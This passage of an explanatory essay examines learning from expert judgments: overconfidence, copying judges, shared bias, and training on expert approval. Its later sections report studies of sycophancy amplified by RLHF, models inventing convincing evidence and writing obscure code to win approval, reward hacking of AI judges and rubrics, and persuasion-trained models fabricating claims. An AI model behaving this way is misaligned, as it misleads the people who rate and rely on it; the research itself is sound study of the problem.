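Requiring people to justify their judgments helps only a little. In *The Role of Complex Thought in Clinical Prediction* (Ruscio, 2000), 112 students used personality test scores to predict how antisocial each of 100 men was. They also gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. Half expected to have to justify their method to other participants in a recorded discussion. Under some conditions, this expectation made their confidence more appropriate, but it was unrelated to their accuracy.

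### Well-calibrated experts

Some experts are very well calibrated. In a comparison by Plous, American weather forecasters were almost perfectly calibrated when predicting rain, while physicians were substantially overconfident when diagnosing pneumonia. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also showed little or no overconfidence. All three well-calibrated groups regularly learn how their judgments turned out, which fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. Feedback is probably not the whole explanation, since these experts also work with odds or probabilities every day, and few psychiatrists do.

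A stronger challenge comes from critics who think psychologists created much of the overconfidence they measured. If a researcher picks questions whose obvious answer is wrong, sensible people will look overconfident. Hogarth cites studies in which people were well calibrated on questions sampled from their natural environment. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, add a statistical objection to the finding that overconfidence is worst on hard questions. Part of that pattern comes from the ends of the scale, since someone who gets every answer right, for example, can't be overconfident.

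Given these criticisms, we can't safely assume that people are overconfident by some standard amount. But Plous also reports experiments in which people made more than 10,000 everyday predictions about their own and others' behaviour, and were still overconfident by 10% to 15%. The critics' arguments also don't easily explain why Oskamp's readers grew more confident about the same questions, or why people preferred the less informative pair of tests.

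### Learning from noisy outcomes

Supplying the missing feedback works well for rain forecasts, but it can work badly when each outcome depends heavily on chance. Suppose that applicants with a certain qualification succeed 60% of the time and applicants without it 50% of the time. A recruiter hires 25 of each and learns how all fifty turn out. There is still about a one in five chance that the group without the qualification will do better, in which case complete and accurate feedback will lead the recruiter to think the qualification is a disadvantage.

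Kahneman and Tversky describe flight school instructors who followed psychologists' advice to praise trainees for good manoeuvres, and noticed that a trainee usually did worse after praise. The instructors concluded that praise was harmful, but an exceptionally good manoeuvre is partly luck, so the next one is likely to be worse whatever the instructor does. For the same reason, trainees tend to improve after an instructor criticizes an unusually bad attempt. Kahneman and Tversky put the problem to graduate students in psychology who had all studied the statistics involved, and none of them gave this explanation.

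Experts in noisy fields therefore need results summarized over many cases, with a suitable comparison group. Even a good summary of the 200 hires wouldn't reveal the recruiter's lack of skill without some information about the other 800 applicants.

### Confidence and case notes as training data

A developer with thousands of expert judgments and few outcomes must decide which judgments an AI should learn from. The developer could give more weight to judgments the experts felt sure about. Overconfidence alone wouldn't rule this out. If experts are right 50% of the time when they claim to be 70% sure, and 70% of the time when they claim to be 90% sure, their confidence is too high but still shows which judgments are more likely to be right.

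The approach fails if confidence has little relation to accuracy, as Plous reports many studies have found. In one, 3,500 magazine readers tried to tell whether descriptions of Cold War actions and policies referred to the United States or the Soviet Union. The average correlation between a reader's confidence and accuracy was 0.08. The most confident readers were more likely than the rest to be men, and about twice as likely to want higher defence spending, but they scored no better than chance. These readers were not experts, so the correlation is little evidence about psychiatrists. But the study does show how a developer who favours confident judgments could end up favouring a certain kind of person.

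Long, fluent case notes are a risky guide for similar reasons. None of these experiments tested case notes as training data, but their results are grounds for suspicion. Oskamp's readers became more confident as they read more, and the Chapmans' clinicians could have written a persuasive note about the strange eyes a suspicious patient had drawn. Human readers may miss such errors because, as Ruscio notes, people often mistake confidence for accuracy, in themselves and in others. Before giving extra weight to confident or well-written judgments, a developer should check whether they were more often right in cases with recorded outcomes.

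## What a copy of an expert inherits

Research since the 1960s has found that a model trained only to copy an expert's decisions, known as a model of the judge, is often slightly more accurate than the expert, even though it is trained without outcome data. This is because the model gives the same answer to the same file every time, which people don't. But it also repeats every mistake that the expert makes consistently.

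### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as looking through a lens. A judge can't see the outcome directly, only cues that are imperfectly related to it, such as test scores or previous convictions. In 1964 other psychologists expressed this idea as an equation that splits a judge's validity into parts. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) uses the equation to show when a copy of a judge should be more accurate than the judge.

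The researcher first writes the cues in each case as numbers, then fits two linear formulas, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. One formula predicts the judge's answers and the other predicts the outcomes. Four correlations follow from them:

- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcome formula's predictions and the real outcomes. It measures how well a weighted sum of these cues can predict the outcome at all.
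- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge formula's predictions and the judge's real answers. It measures how consistently the judge sticks to one set of weights.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge weights the cues roughly as the outcomes warrant.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge departs from the formula for good reasons, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that nobody coded.

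The judge's validity is then

G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The first term is the accuracy the judge gets from weighing the cues, and the second is the accuracy from any further knowledge.

A linear copy is the judge's own formula, applied without lapses. Setting Rₛ to 1 removes the second term, so the copy's validity is simply G·Rₑ. Subtracting the judge's validity from the copy's shows that the copy is more accurate when

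G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) > C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

The left side is the validity the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is the judge's useful knowledge that is missing from the formula. If the judge has no such knowledge, C is zero, and the copy of any inconsistent judge with some validity will be better than the judge.

Without outcomes, a supervisor can calculate only one of the four correlations, Rₛ. The other three compare the judge with what really happened.

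### Twenty-nine clinicians and their copies

Goldberg proposed copying an expert only for settings where nobody has usable outcome data. His example was a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has to judge from a telephone interview whether a caller will attempt suicide, and only occasionally learns what happened. Goldberg asked whether anyone could raise the psychologist's validity from, say, 0.40 to 0.50 without collecting outcomes.

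To test the idea, Goldberg needed a case where the answers were known. Paul Meehl had collected the personality test results of 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, and each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had looked at the eleven scores in each patient's profile and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the ratings and the formulas' predictions with the diagnoses.

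| Method | Validity | Does it need known diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical clinician | 0.28 | No |
| Copy of the typical clinician | 0.31 | No |
| Copy of the 29 clinicians' average rating | 0.33 | No |
| Average rating of all 29 clinicians | 0.35 | No |
| Most accurate clinician | 0.39 | Yes, to identify the clinician |
| Copy with the highest validity | 0.43 | Yes, to identify the copy |
| Simple formula built on known diagnoses | 0.44 | Yes |

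For the typical clinician, G was 0.68 and Rₑ was 0.46, which multiply to give the copy's 0.31. Rₛ was 0.77, so perfect consistency added 0.31 × 0.23, or about 0.072. C was 0.08, and losing that extra knowledge subtracted about 0.046. The net gain of about 0.026 is close to the observed 0.03. With these values of G, Rₑ and Rₛ, the original would have been better than its copy if C had been above about 0.13.

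The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 copies were more accurate than the clinicians they copied. When Goldberg fitted each copy to only a seventh of the patients and tested it on the rest, 79% of the copies were still more accurate than their clinicians.

Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings worked better than copying one clinician, and a copy of the average did slightly worse than the average itself. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, raising Rₛ to 0.89, so a copy had little left to gain. Averaging also made the clinicians' extra knowledge easier to see, raising C to 0.13. But it requires every clinician to rate every patient, so Goldberg suggested copying the average where clinicians' time is scarce.

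Copying the best clinician would have been better still, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify that person without the diagnoses. Clinicians' consistency was unrelated to their accuracy. Copies of clinicians who agreed closely with the group average were about as good as the average, while copies of the dissenters were much better or much worse.

The diagnoses in this study were themselves clinical opinions, though based on fuller information. If the diagnosing clinicians and the 29 psychologists shared a mistaken idea about psychosis, judgments based on that idea would have been scored as accurate. Goldberg also quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about what some piece of information means, a simulation of them will misuse that information too.

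### When copying fails

Later reviews found larger gains on average, but hardly any for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 papers. Judges had an average validity of 0.55 and their copies 0.64. The gain was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 in the 27 tasks with expert judges.

One reason is that C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. Experts seem to have known things that the formulas missed, and copying discarded that knowledge. Copies also had a larger advantage when outcomes were more predictable and judges were less consistent. Most of the 259 tasks were laboratory exercises, with an average Rₑ of 0.79 compared with 0.46 for Goldberg's patients, so the average gain probably overstates what copying would do for a psychiatrist.

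Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies in which judges could learn from feedback because, they argued, real decision-makers rarely get any. Their review is therefore the closer match for parole boards and recruiters. Across 52 tasks, the copy's average gain over the judge was 0.07, and in ten tasks the copy was no better. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, with a margin of error for experts that included zero. Correcting a subset of the tasks for measurement error raised the estimated gain to 0.23 and made it larger for experts than for novices, so it remains unclear which group benefits more.

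Some studies in that review involve decisions similar to those discussed here, and their results are mixed. Copying raised validity by 0.06 when psychologists and psychiatrists predicted which inpatients would become violent within a week. It made no difference when psychologists and case managers predicted violence among new prisoners, and it lowered validity by 0.08 when managers predicted which recruits would succeed at selling life insurance.

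A copy sometimes does worse than its expert because of the formula it uses. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their copies 72%, and Libby concluded that copying had failed. Goldberg noticed that a few firms had extreme ratios, which distort a weighted sum. He rescaled the ratios and refitted the copies, and 72% of the copies then did better than the officers they were based on.

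Modern AI systems can learn more complicated patterns than a weighted sum, so a modern copy could keep some of what Goldberg's formulas lost. If a clinician treats two symptoms as alarming only when they occur together, a neural network can learn that rule from enough examples. But it can't learn from what the clinician saw in the room if nobody wrote it down. It can also learn the clinician's complicated mistakes as easily as their insights.

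### How much of the expertise is in the weights

A copy of an expert may succeed because it captures the expert's subtle sense of how much each cue matters. Dawes tested that explanation in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) by comparing copies with formulas whose weights came from no expert. He and his colleague Corrigan generated ten thousand formulas for each of five prediction tasks. The size of each weight was random, but its direction was sensible, so that higher school grades, for example, raised the predicted university grade. They also tried putting all the cues on a common scale and weighting them equally.

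| Task | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values an experimenter assigned to shapes | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

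Random weights did about as well as the copies, and equal weights did better than the copies in every task, so the judges' particular weights contributed little or nothing. Different sensible weightings tend to give similar answers. For example, if one formula counts the first of two unrelated cues double and another counts the second double, their predictions still correlate at 0.80.

Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for and whether more of it is a good or bad sign, but poor at combining their observations. For example, a model that copied the overall severity ratings of Einhorn's pathologists would have been useless, but a formula could use the features they had rated separately. A developer may therefore get more from experts by asking them to record specific observations than by training a model on their final verdicts.

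Equal weighting is an easy baseline for judging a copy because it needs neither outcomes nor a model of anyone's judgments. But it does depend on correctly identifying whether each sign counts for or against a conclusion. Clinicians who wrongly believe that unusual eyes in a drawing indicate suspicion would put that sign into an equal-weight formula too, and their judgments would not reveal the mistake.

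Having some outcomes doesn't guarantee a better formula, either. The study of faculty ratings had only 111 students, and a formula fitted to their outcomes had a correlation of 0.38 with outcomes in new cases, compared with 0.48 for equal weights. Dawes's rule of thumb was that fitted weights are worth using only when there are at least 15 or 20 cases per cue.

### Noise can average out, shared bias cannot

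Suppose a group of psychiatrists rates patients' risk of violence on a 100-point scale, and each psychiatrist overrates patients with one notorious offence in the distant past by 3 points on average. Each rating also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The mean squared error of a rating for these patients is the square of the shared bias plus the square of the standard deviation, which is 9 + 16 = 25.

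A perfect, noise-free copy has an error of 9, which is a big improvement and requires no outcome data. Averaging several psychiatrists also reduces error, since the average of n independent ratings has an error of 9 + 16/n. The error is 13 with four psychiatrists, 10 with sixteen, and 9.16 with a hundred, and adding more can't bring it below 9.

Training on more experts does reduce errors that differ from person to person. If each psychiatrist also had a personal leaning that stayed the same across cases but varied between colleagues with a standard deviation of 2, a copy of one psychiatrist would inherit it and have an average error of 13. A copy trained on the whole group would return to about 9.

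A supervisor can measure the 16 without any outcomes, by asking psychiatrists to rate the same patients twice or by comparing colleagues' ratings, but can't detect the 9 from ratings alone. To a supervisor who has only the ratings, the copy's error therefore appears to have fallen from 16 to zero.

Validity can also hide a shared bias. If the psychiatrists overrated every patient by 3 points, the correlation with violence wouldn't change, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a bias against some patients changes the order, and in the lens model equation it will often appear as a lower G. Every psychiatrist's copy would then have a low G for the same reason.

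### Copying a crowd

Laqueur and Copus proposed using the averaging effect in parole decisions, a method they called "synthetic crowdsourcing". A few commissioners from a larger board normally decide a prisoner's case, so the result depends partly on who is sitting that day. A model trained on the whole board's decisions can estimate how the commissioners as a group would tend to decide the case. The model they built for New York is different because it learned from arrests.

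A board could use such an estimate to spot decisions that depart from its usual practice, which would make parole fairer in one respect. But if the usual practice is wrong, the estimate would be wrong too.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found the same kind of gain in a neural network that imitated chess players. They trained models to predict the next move using only games from the chess site Lichess between players below a chosen rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player they had learned from.

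The result depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses its moves. The model gives every possible move in a position a probability, based on how often people play it. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, and at a temperature near zero, it always plays the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in an idealized setting, a model at temperature 1 can't do better than its best teacher, because its expected score is the average of its teachers' scores. At a low temperature, the model in effect takes a majority vote among its teachers. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote removes many of their blunders. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions.

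The example of the three commissioners and the ten invented prisoners illustrates the proof. A model trained on all the commissioners' answers gives prisoner 3 a 100% chance of a "yes" and prisoners 1, 2 and 4 a 67% chance each. At temperature 1 it gets seven of the ten prisoners right on average, the same number as each commissioner. At a low temperature it answers "yes" for all four men police later arrested and gets eight right. It is still wrong about prisoners 5 and 6, because it gives them a 100% chance of a "yes" too.

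The model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues think averaging stopped helping because the players' moves and mistakes varied less, which left less noise to remove. They add that their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

We have reason to expect less from a crowd of psychiatrists than from a crowd of chess players. A chess player who makes a bad move soon loses the game, which tends to eliminate shared mistakes. Psychiatrists are rarely corrected this way, and the Chapmans' experiments showed that people can arrive at the same false belief independently. The chess records also included each game's result, although Zhang and colleagues didn't reward the models for winning.

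### Language models as accidental copies

A language model may resemble human judges even if nobody trained it on their decisions, because it learned from human writing. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024), Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo whether each of 1,000 defendants in Florida would commit another crime within two years. They compared the answers with the majority vote of twenty online workers per defendant, and with the predictions of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts.

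The models' answers matched the workers' for 83% to 87% of defendants, but matched COMPAS's for only 60% to 67%. The models were no more accurate than the workers. Their agreement with the workers doesn't prove that they inherited human errors, because both had the same short description of each defendant and could have drawn the same sensible conclusions from it. All three models also predicted reoffending much too often, while the workers' predictions came close to the true rate.

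These models are now well out of date, so their accuracy is little guide to that of current ones. More usefully, Mallari and colleagues found that adding the workers' verdicts to the prompt made the models more accurate, but adding the COMPAS scores helped more. The models already agreed with the workers on most cases, so the verdicts added less information than scores from a separate assessment.

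A language model can also react to things that should be irrelevant. Accuracy generally rose when Mallari and colleagues attached a photo of a face, and it rose about as much when they attached a blank placeholder. They attribute this to the mere presence of an image, but the prompts with images also contained an extra instruction telling the model that it was a judge, which could be the cause. Either way, such a model adds errors that a perfect copy of the expert would not have.

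### Data from outside the experts' judgments

To correct an error that all the experts share, an AI needs information that didn't come from their judgments. In Goldberg's study, the simple formula, which added three of the test scores and subtracted two others, did better (0.44) than the average of all 29 clinicians (0.35). The known diagnoses had shown which scores to use.

The information doesn't have to be the final outcome. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, describes a large company that screened software engineers' résumés with an algorithm. The company trained it to predict which applicants would pass the interviews and get a job offer, rather than which ones its screeners would choose. In a field experiment, the algorithm overrode the screeners' decisions for randomly selected applicants.

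Applicants picked by the algorithm whom the screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interviews than applicants whom both would have picked. The interviewers didn't know how each applicant had been selected. Those hired were also more productive, by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The gains came from unconventional applicants, such as those without a referral, previous experience or a degree from an elite college. A simple linear formula that approximated the algorithm could recover 70% to 90% of the productivity benefit, which fits Dawes's finding that complicated weighting adds little.

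The algorithm could learn about unconventional applicants only because the screeners had been inconsistent and let some through. Cowgill modeled the effect of this inconsistency, or noise, mathematically. Suppose a screener repeatedly chooses between two applicants, one from a famous college with a 20% chance of passing the interview and one from an obscure college with a 60% chance. The screener is biased towards the famous college but sometimes picks the other applicant on a whim. The company's records show only who received an offer, and the algorithm always picks the type of applicant with more offers.

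| Per 100 choices | Screener picks the obscure college 30 times | Screener picks the obscure college 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Offers to applicants from the obscure college | 18 | 12 |
| Offers to applicants from the famous college | 14 | 16 |
| Total offers under the screener | 32 | 28 |
| Algorithm's choice | Always the obscure college | Always the famous college |
| Total offers under the algorithm | 60 | 20 |

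With the more erratic screener, the algorithm overcomes the bias and nearly doubles the number of offers. With the steadier one, it makes the bias absolute and does worse than the screener, whose inconsistency gave some good applicants a chance. The tipping point here is 25 picks in 100. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, infers that experts' labels may be poor training data if the experts are too consistent. In this example, a company could avoid much of the problem by also recording who failed the interview, so that the algorithm could compare pass rates instead of counting offers.

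Two common checks on an algorithm can mislead a supervisor here. The first is how well it predicts the historical records. Cowgill shows that the fit can be excellent when a consistent bias makes the records easy to predict, and is limited in the noisy settings where an algorithm can correct a bias. The second is inspecting the algorithm's weights. An algorithm that penalizes inexperience can still help inexperienced applicants if the human screeners penalized inexperience more.

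Cowgill's company still relied on its employees' opinions to decide who passed the interviews, so the algorithm would have learned any prejudices they shared with the screeners. The productivity figures are better evidence, although they exist only for people the company hired. *A Brave New World of Hiring* reports a field experiment that followed applicants into the labour market and found that an AI assessment of their interviews predicted success in employment substantially better than human recruiters did. This tests accuracy more fairly than asking whether recruiters liked the AI's choices.

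Published research is another outside source. A language model can learn from studies of which Rorschach signs are valid, as well as from the notes of clinicians who never read those studies. An AI that advises recruiters could draw on decades of evidence about which selection methods work, a question Dakin and Armstrong's consultants mostly got wrong. Outside data can have its own biases, as arrest records do when policing is uneven, but they may at least differ from the experts' biases.

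Outside knowledge is of little use if training discourages the AI from acting on it. Suppose a model has learned from criminology that men in their seventies rarely commit violent crimes, and a developer then trains it to match the parole board's decisions. Each time the model recommends releasing someone like prisoner 5, the recommendation is scored as an error and the model becomes more likely to recommend refusal. After training, it may still be able to explain the research on age and crime correctly, but it will recommend what the board would have decided.

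## Training on expert approval, and what the AI's confidence means

Many developers train an AI to produce answers that experts will rate highly, rather than to imitate what experts would say. This suits fields where experts can recognize good work more easily than they can produce it, and the AI's answers can become much better than anything the experts would have written. But the AI also gets better at whatever else earns high ratings, which may have nothing to do with being right.

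### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Suppose a developer is building an assistant for psychiatrists. The assistant writes two answers to the same question, and a psychiatrist picks the better one. After thousands of such choices, the developer trains a reward model to give each answer a score, r, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a psychiatrist would pick. In the most common version, the predicted chance that a psychiatrist picks answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance is about 73%. This method treats psychiatrists' choices as evidence of a single underlying score, but psychiatrists often disagree about AI answers. According to *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major papers on this kind of training don't report how well their raters agreed.

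The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original assistant. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal result of this training. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score for the answer and β measures how hard the developer optimizes.

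Suppose a psychiatrist mentions a wrong diagnosis. Before training, the assistant goes along with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters slightly prefer agreement and pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time, so that answer scores one point higher. With β at 1, the trained assistant agrees with the mistake 40% of the time. With β at 2 it agrees 65% of the time, and with β at 3, 83%. An AI trained to copy psychiatrists would go along with a colleague's mistake only about as often as psychiatrists do.

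Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when answers with that trait tend to have a higher e^(βr) among the original model's answers. This applies to good traits too, so the assistant will give more correct answers if they score higher. If a rating is the sum of quality and charm, and the two vary equally and independently between answers, then on average half of any gain in ratings from picking the top-scoring answers will come from charm. If the two conflict, for example because an honest "I don't know" disappoints the rater, quality can fall while ratings rise. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI scores better by exploiting errors in the scoring.

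Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. But they define sycophancy as agreement with a *false* belief, so somebody has to know which beliefs are false. A developer can check beliefs about arithmetic, but it is much harder to check a psychiatrist's belief about which patients are dangerous.

### More convincing but no more correct

The best-known experiment on this problem used tasks with known answers, so researchers could compare approval with correctness. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They hired 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students experienced in programming to judge outputs from before and after training. Judges had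 three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more when they were right.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot ratings and one on people's judgments of arguments in the same task. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their judges mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved.

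| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers judged correct before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when defending wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the judges' tests. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't getting lazy.

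Later work has weakened this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passages, so the model being trained couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't be used to check whether it had. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the study with human judges. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and dispute only how strongly this experiment supports that claim.

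*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that real people with limited time can't check long articles either, and that popular training software often cuts texts short. The critics seem right about ordinary reading tasks, where a developer would supply the passage. But a psychiatrist who rates a risk assessment lacks the deciding fact, much as those reward models did, because it isn't in the file. The original setup may therefore be a better analogy for psychiatry than for reading. Missing information doesn't always lead to reward hacking, though. When Chandna and colleagues gave their newer model the shortened passages, it learned little, but it didn't get worse as its reward rose.

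### Rising scores, falling quality

Newer experiments found the same pattern with AI judges in place of people. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the right answers only to measure accuracy. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. In a second version, a critic attacked each solution before the judge decided, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues point out that without such answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

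Detailed marking guides help, but they still miss some faults in answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical questions, using a separate guide (or rubric) for each question. A panel of three leading AI models compared its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the guides, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. The trained model's answers were much wordier, and on a seven-point scale they scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness.

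The guides may explain this, since about 90% of their marks were for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% were for avoiding errors or unwanted content. An expert can more easily list what a good answer should mention than every way it could be subtly wrong. A model can therefore gain marks by adding more claims, even if some are false.

Despite these results, training on expert guidance may sometimes help. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports small gains that held up when checked by two AI judges that never saw the guide. In one comparison, the average score rose from 0.743 to 0.755. But the judges rated how good the answers appeared, so they could have missed an error they shared with the guide.

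Rewarding persuasion alone produces more extreme behaviour. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), small models trained only to change a stubborn listener's beliefs went from making about one invented claim per conversation to more than six. Expert raters reward much more than persuasion, so this result is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

### Ratings given too early

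Part of the problem is that people usually rate advice before they know how it worked out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with a shopping chatbot that had access to each product's features. They trained one version on ratings an AI judge gave right after the conversation, and another on ratings the judge gave after seeing a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

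They then tested both versions on 200 people. Those who used the first chatbot rated it 3.74 out of 5 at the end of the conversation, but only 2.65 after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. The second chatbot scored 3.69 before and 3.71 after. Regret, measured by whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate to help. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. That helps, but it only removes the reward for making a good impression. Simulating a purchase requires a list of product features, while simulating a patient's next six years requires knowledge that psychiatry lacks. If the simulator reproduces psychiatrists' mistaken beliefs, the AI will learn them from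 the simulated outcomes.

### Going back to the expert

Another approach is to keep collecting expert judgments as the AI changes. Ye and Benton tested their training loop on short stories by Qwen3-8B, a small model, and on Claude Haiku 4.5's plans for alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model again stood in for the expert, and the reward model was about as capable as the model being trained.

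Without fresh feedback, the reward model soon stopped being useful. The expert's grades rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps. Ye and Benton tried two ways of updating the reward model. In one, they put the expert's comments or a marking guide into its instructions. Every 50 steps, they collected about 100 new expert grades of the AI's answers, and they updated the instructions when the grades had clearly fallen. In the other, they retrained the reward model on new expert feedback at fixed intervals.

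The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. Training in which the expert grades every answer counts as 100%.

| Method | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak reward model, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Retrained reward model | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

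Written comments mattered a great deal, because a reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores broke down within 200 steps of every update. Ye and Benton found that over-optimization was hard to reverse, so checking often also matters.

All of this assumes that the expert's grades are worth maximizing. The grades determine the final score, and a fall in them is the only sign that training has gone too far. If the expert admires a certain kind of worthless experiment, the AI can learn to propose it, and the grades will rise, so the problem will go undetected. Ye and Benton say their method is for tasks where experts can still judge well but have time to judge only a few answers. Parole boards and psychiatrists, by contrast, often have plenty of judgments but little reason to trust them.

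### What the rater believed

Some of a rater's errors come from misunderstanding what the AI did. In an early example of RLHF, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera, and the raters approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating the approval as a judgment of what the raters believed they had seen. The AI would then learn that people want it to grasp the ball.

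Their theory describes an output by its features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security flaw. An output's true worth is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the rater values that feature. The rating is the same sum, but with the strengths the rater *believes* are present. If a developer knows what the rater believed about enough outputs, the developer can find the values by solving a set of simple equations.

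Suppose a rater gives 3 points to a working program without noticing its security flaw, and −5 points to a similar program whose flaw is obvious. The difference shows that the rater values a flaw at −8, so the first program is really worth −5 too. But if the rater never notices a flaw in any program, the ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are and are consistent even with a reward that favours them.

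The same idea could separate a parole board's values from its mistakes. When the board refuses parole to an elderly prisoner it wrongly believes is dangerous, a developer could interpret the refusal as "keep dangerous people in prison" rather than "keep elderly murderers in prison". Copying the board's decisions loses this distinction. To make it, the developer has to know both what the board believed and how dangerous the prisoner actually was. Lang and Forré tentatively propose that large AI models could supply this knowledge, which would require the AI to know more about the facts than the board does. Their work is theoretical so far.

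Beliefs about the AI itself also affect ratings. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing what people believed about an AI's abilities changed which of its actions they preferred. A rater who overestimates an AI's skill might approve a risky first step, believing the AI can finish the job safely when it can't.

If a developer does nothing about raters' mistakes, a more capable AI may only learn them better. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when an evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern the AI can learn, every sufficiently capable and adaptable AI will eventually give the answers the evaluator would mark as right, even when they are false. The proof concerns an idealized AI, but it is a reason to doubt that greater capability alone will fix the problem.

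### Calibrated to the experts

An AI can also output a confidence level, which a supervisor might hope to use to decide which of its judgments to trust. What that confidence means depends on the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on psychiatrists' yes-or-no predictions of violence. For each case the model outputs a probability p, and the usual training penalty is −log(p) if the psychiatrist said yes and −log(1 − p) if the psychiatrist said no, regardless of whether the patient became violent. If a share q of psychiatrists say yes to cases of a certain kind, the average penalty is −q·log(p) − (1 − q)·log(1 − p), which is lowest when p equals q. A well-trained model therefore gives the share of psychiatrists who would say yes.

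| Invented group of patients | Psychiatrists who predict violence | Probability the AI reports | Patients who become violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notorious offence long ago | 100% | Nearly 100% | 40% |
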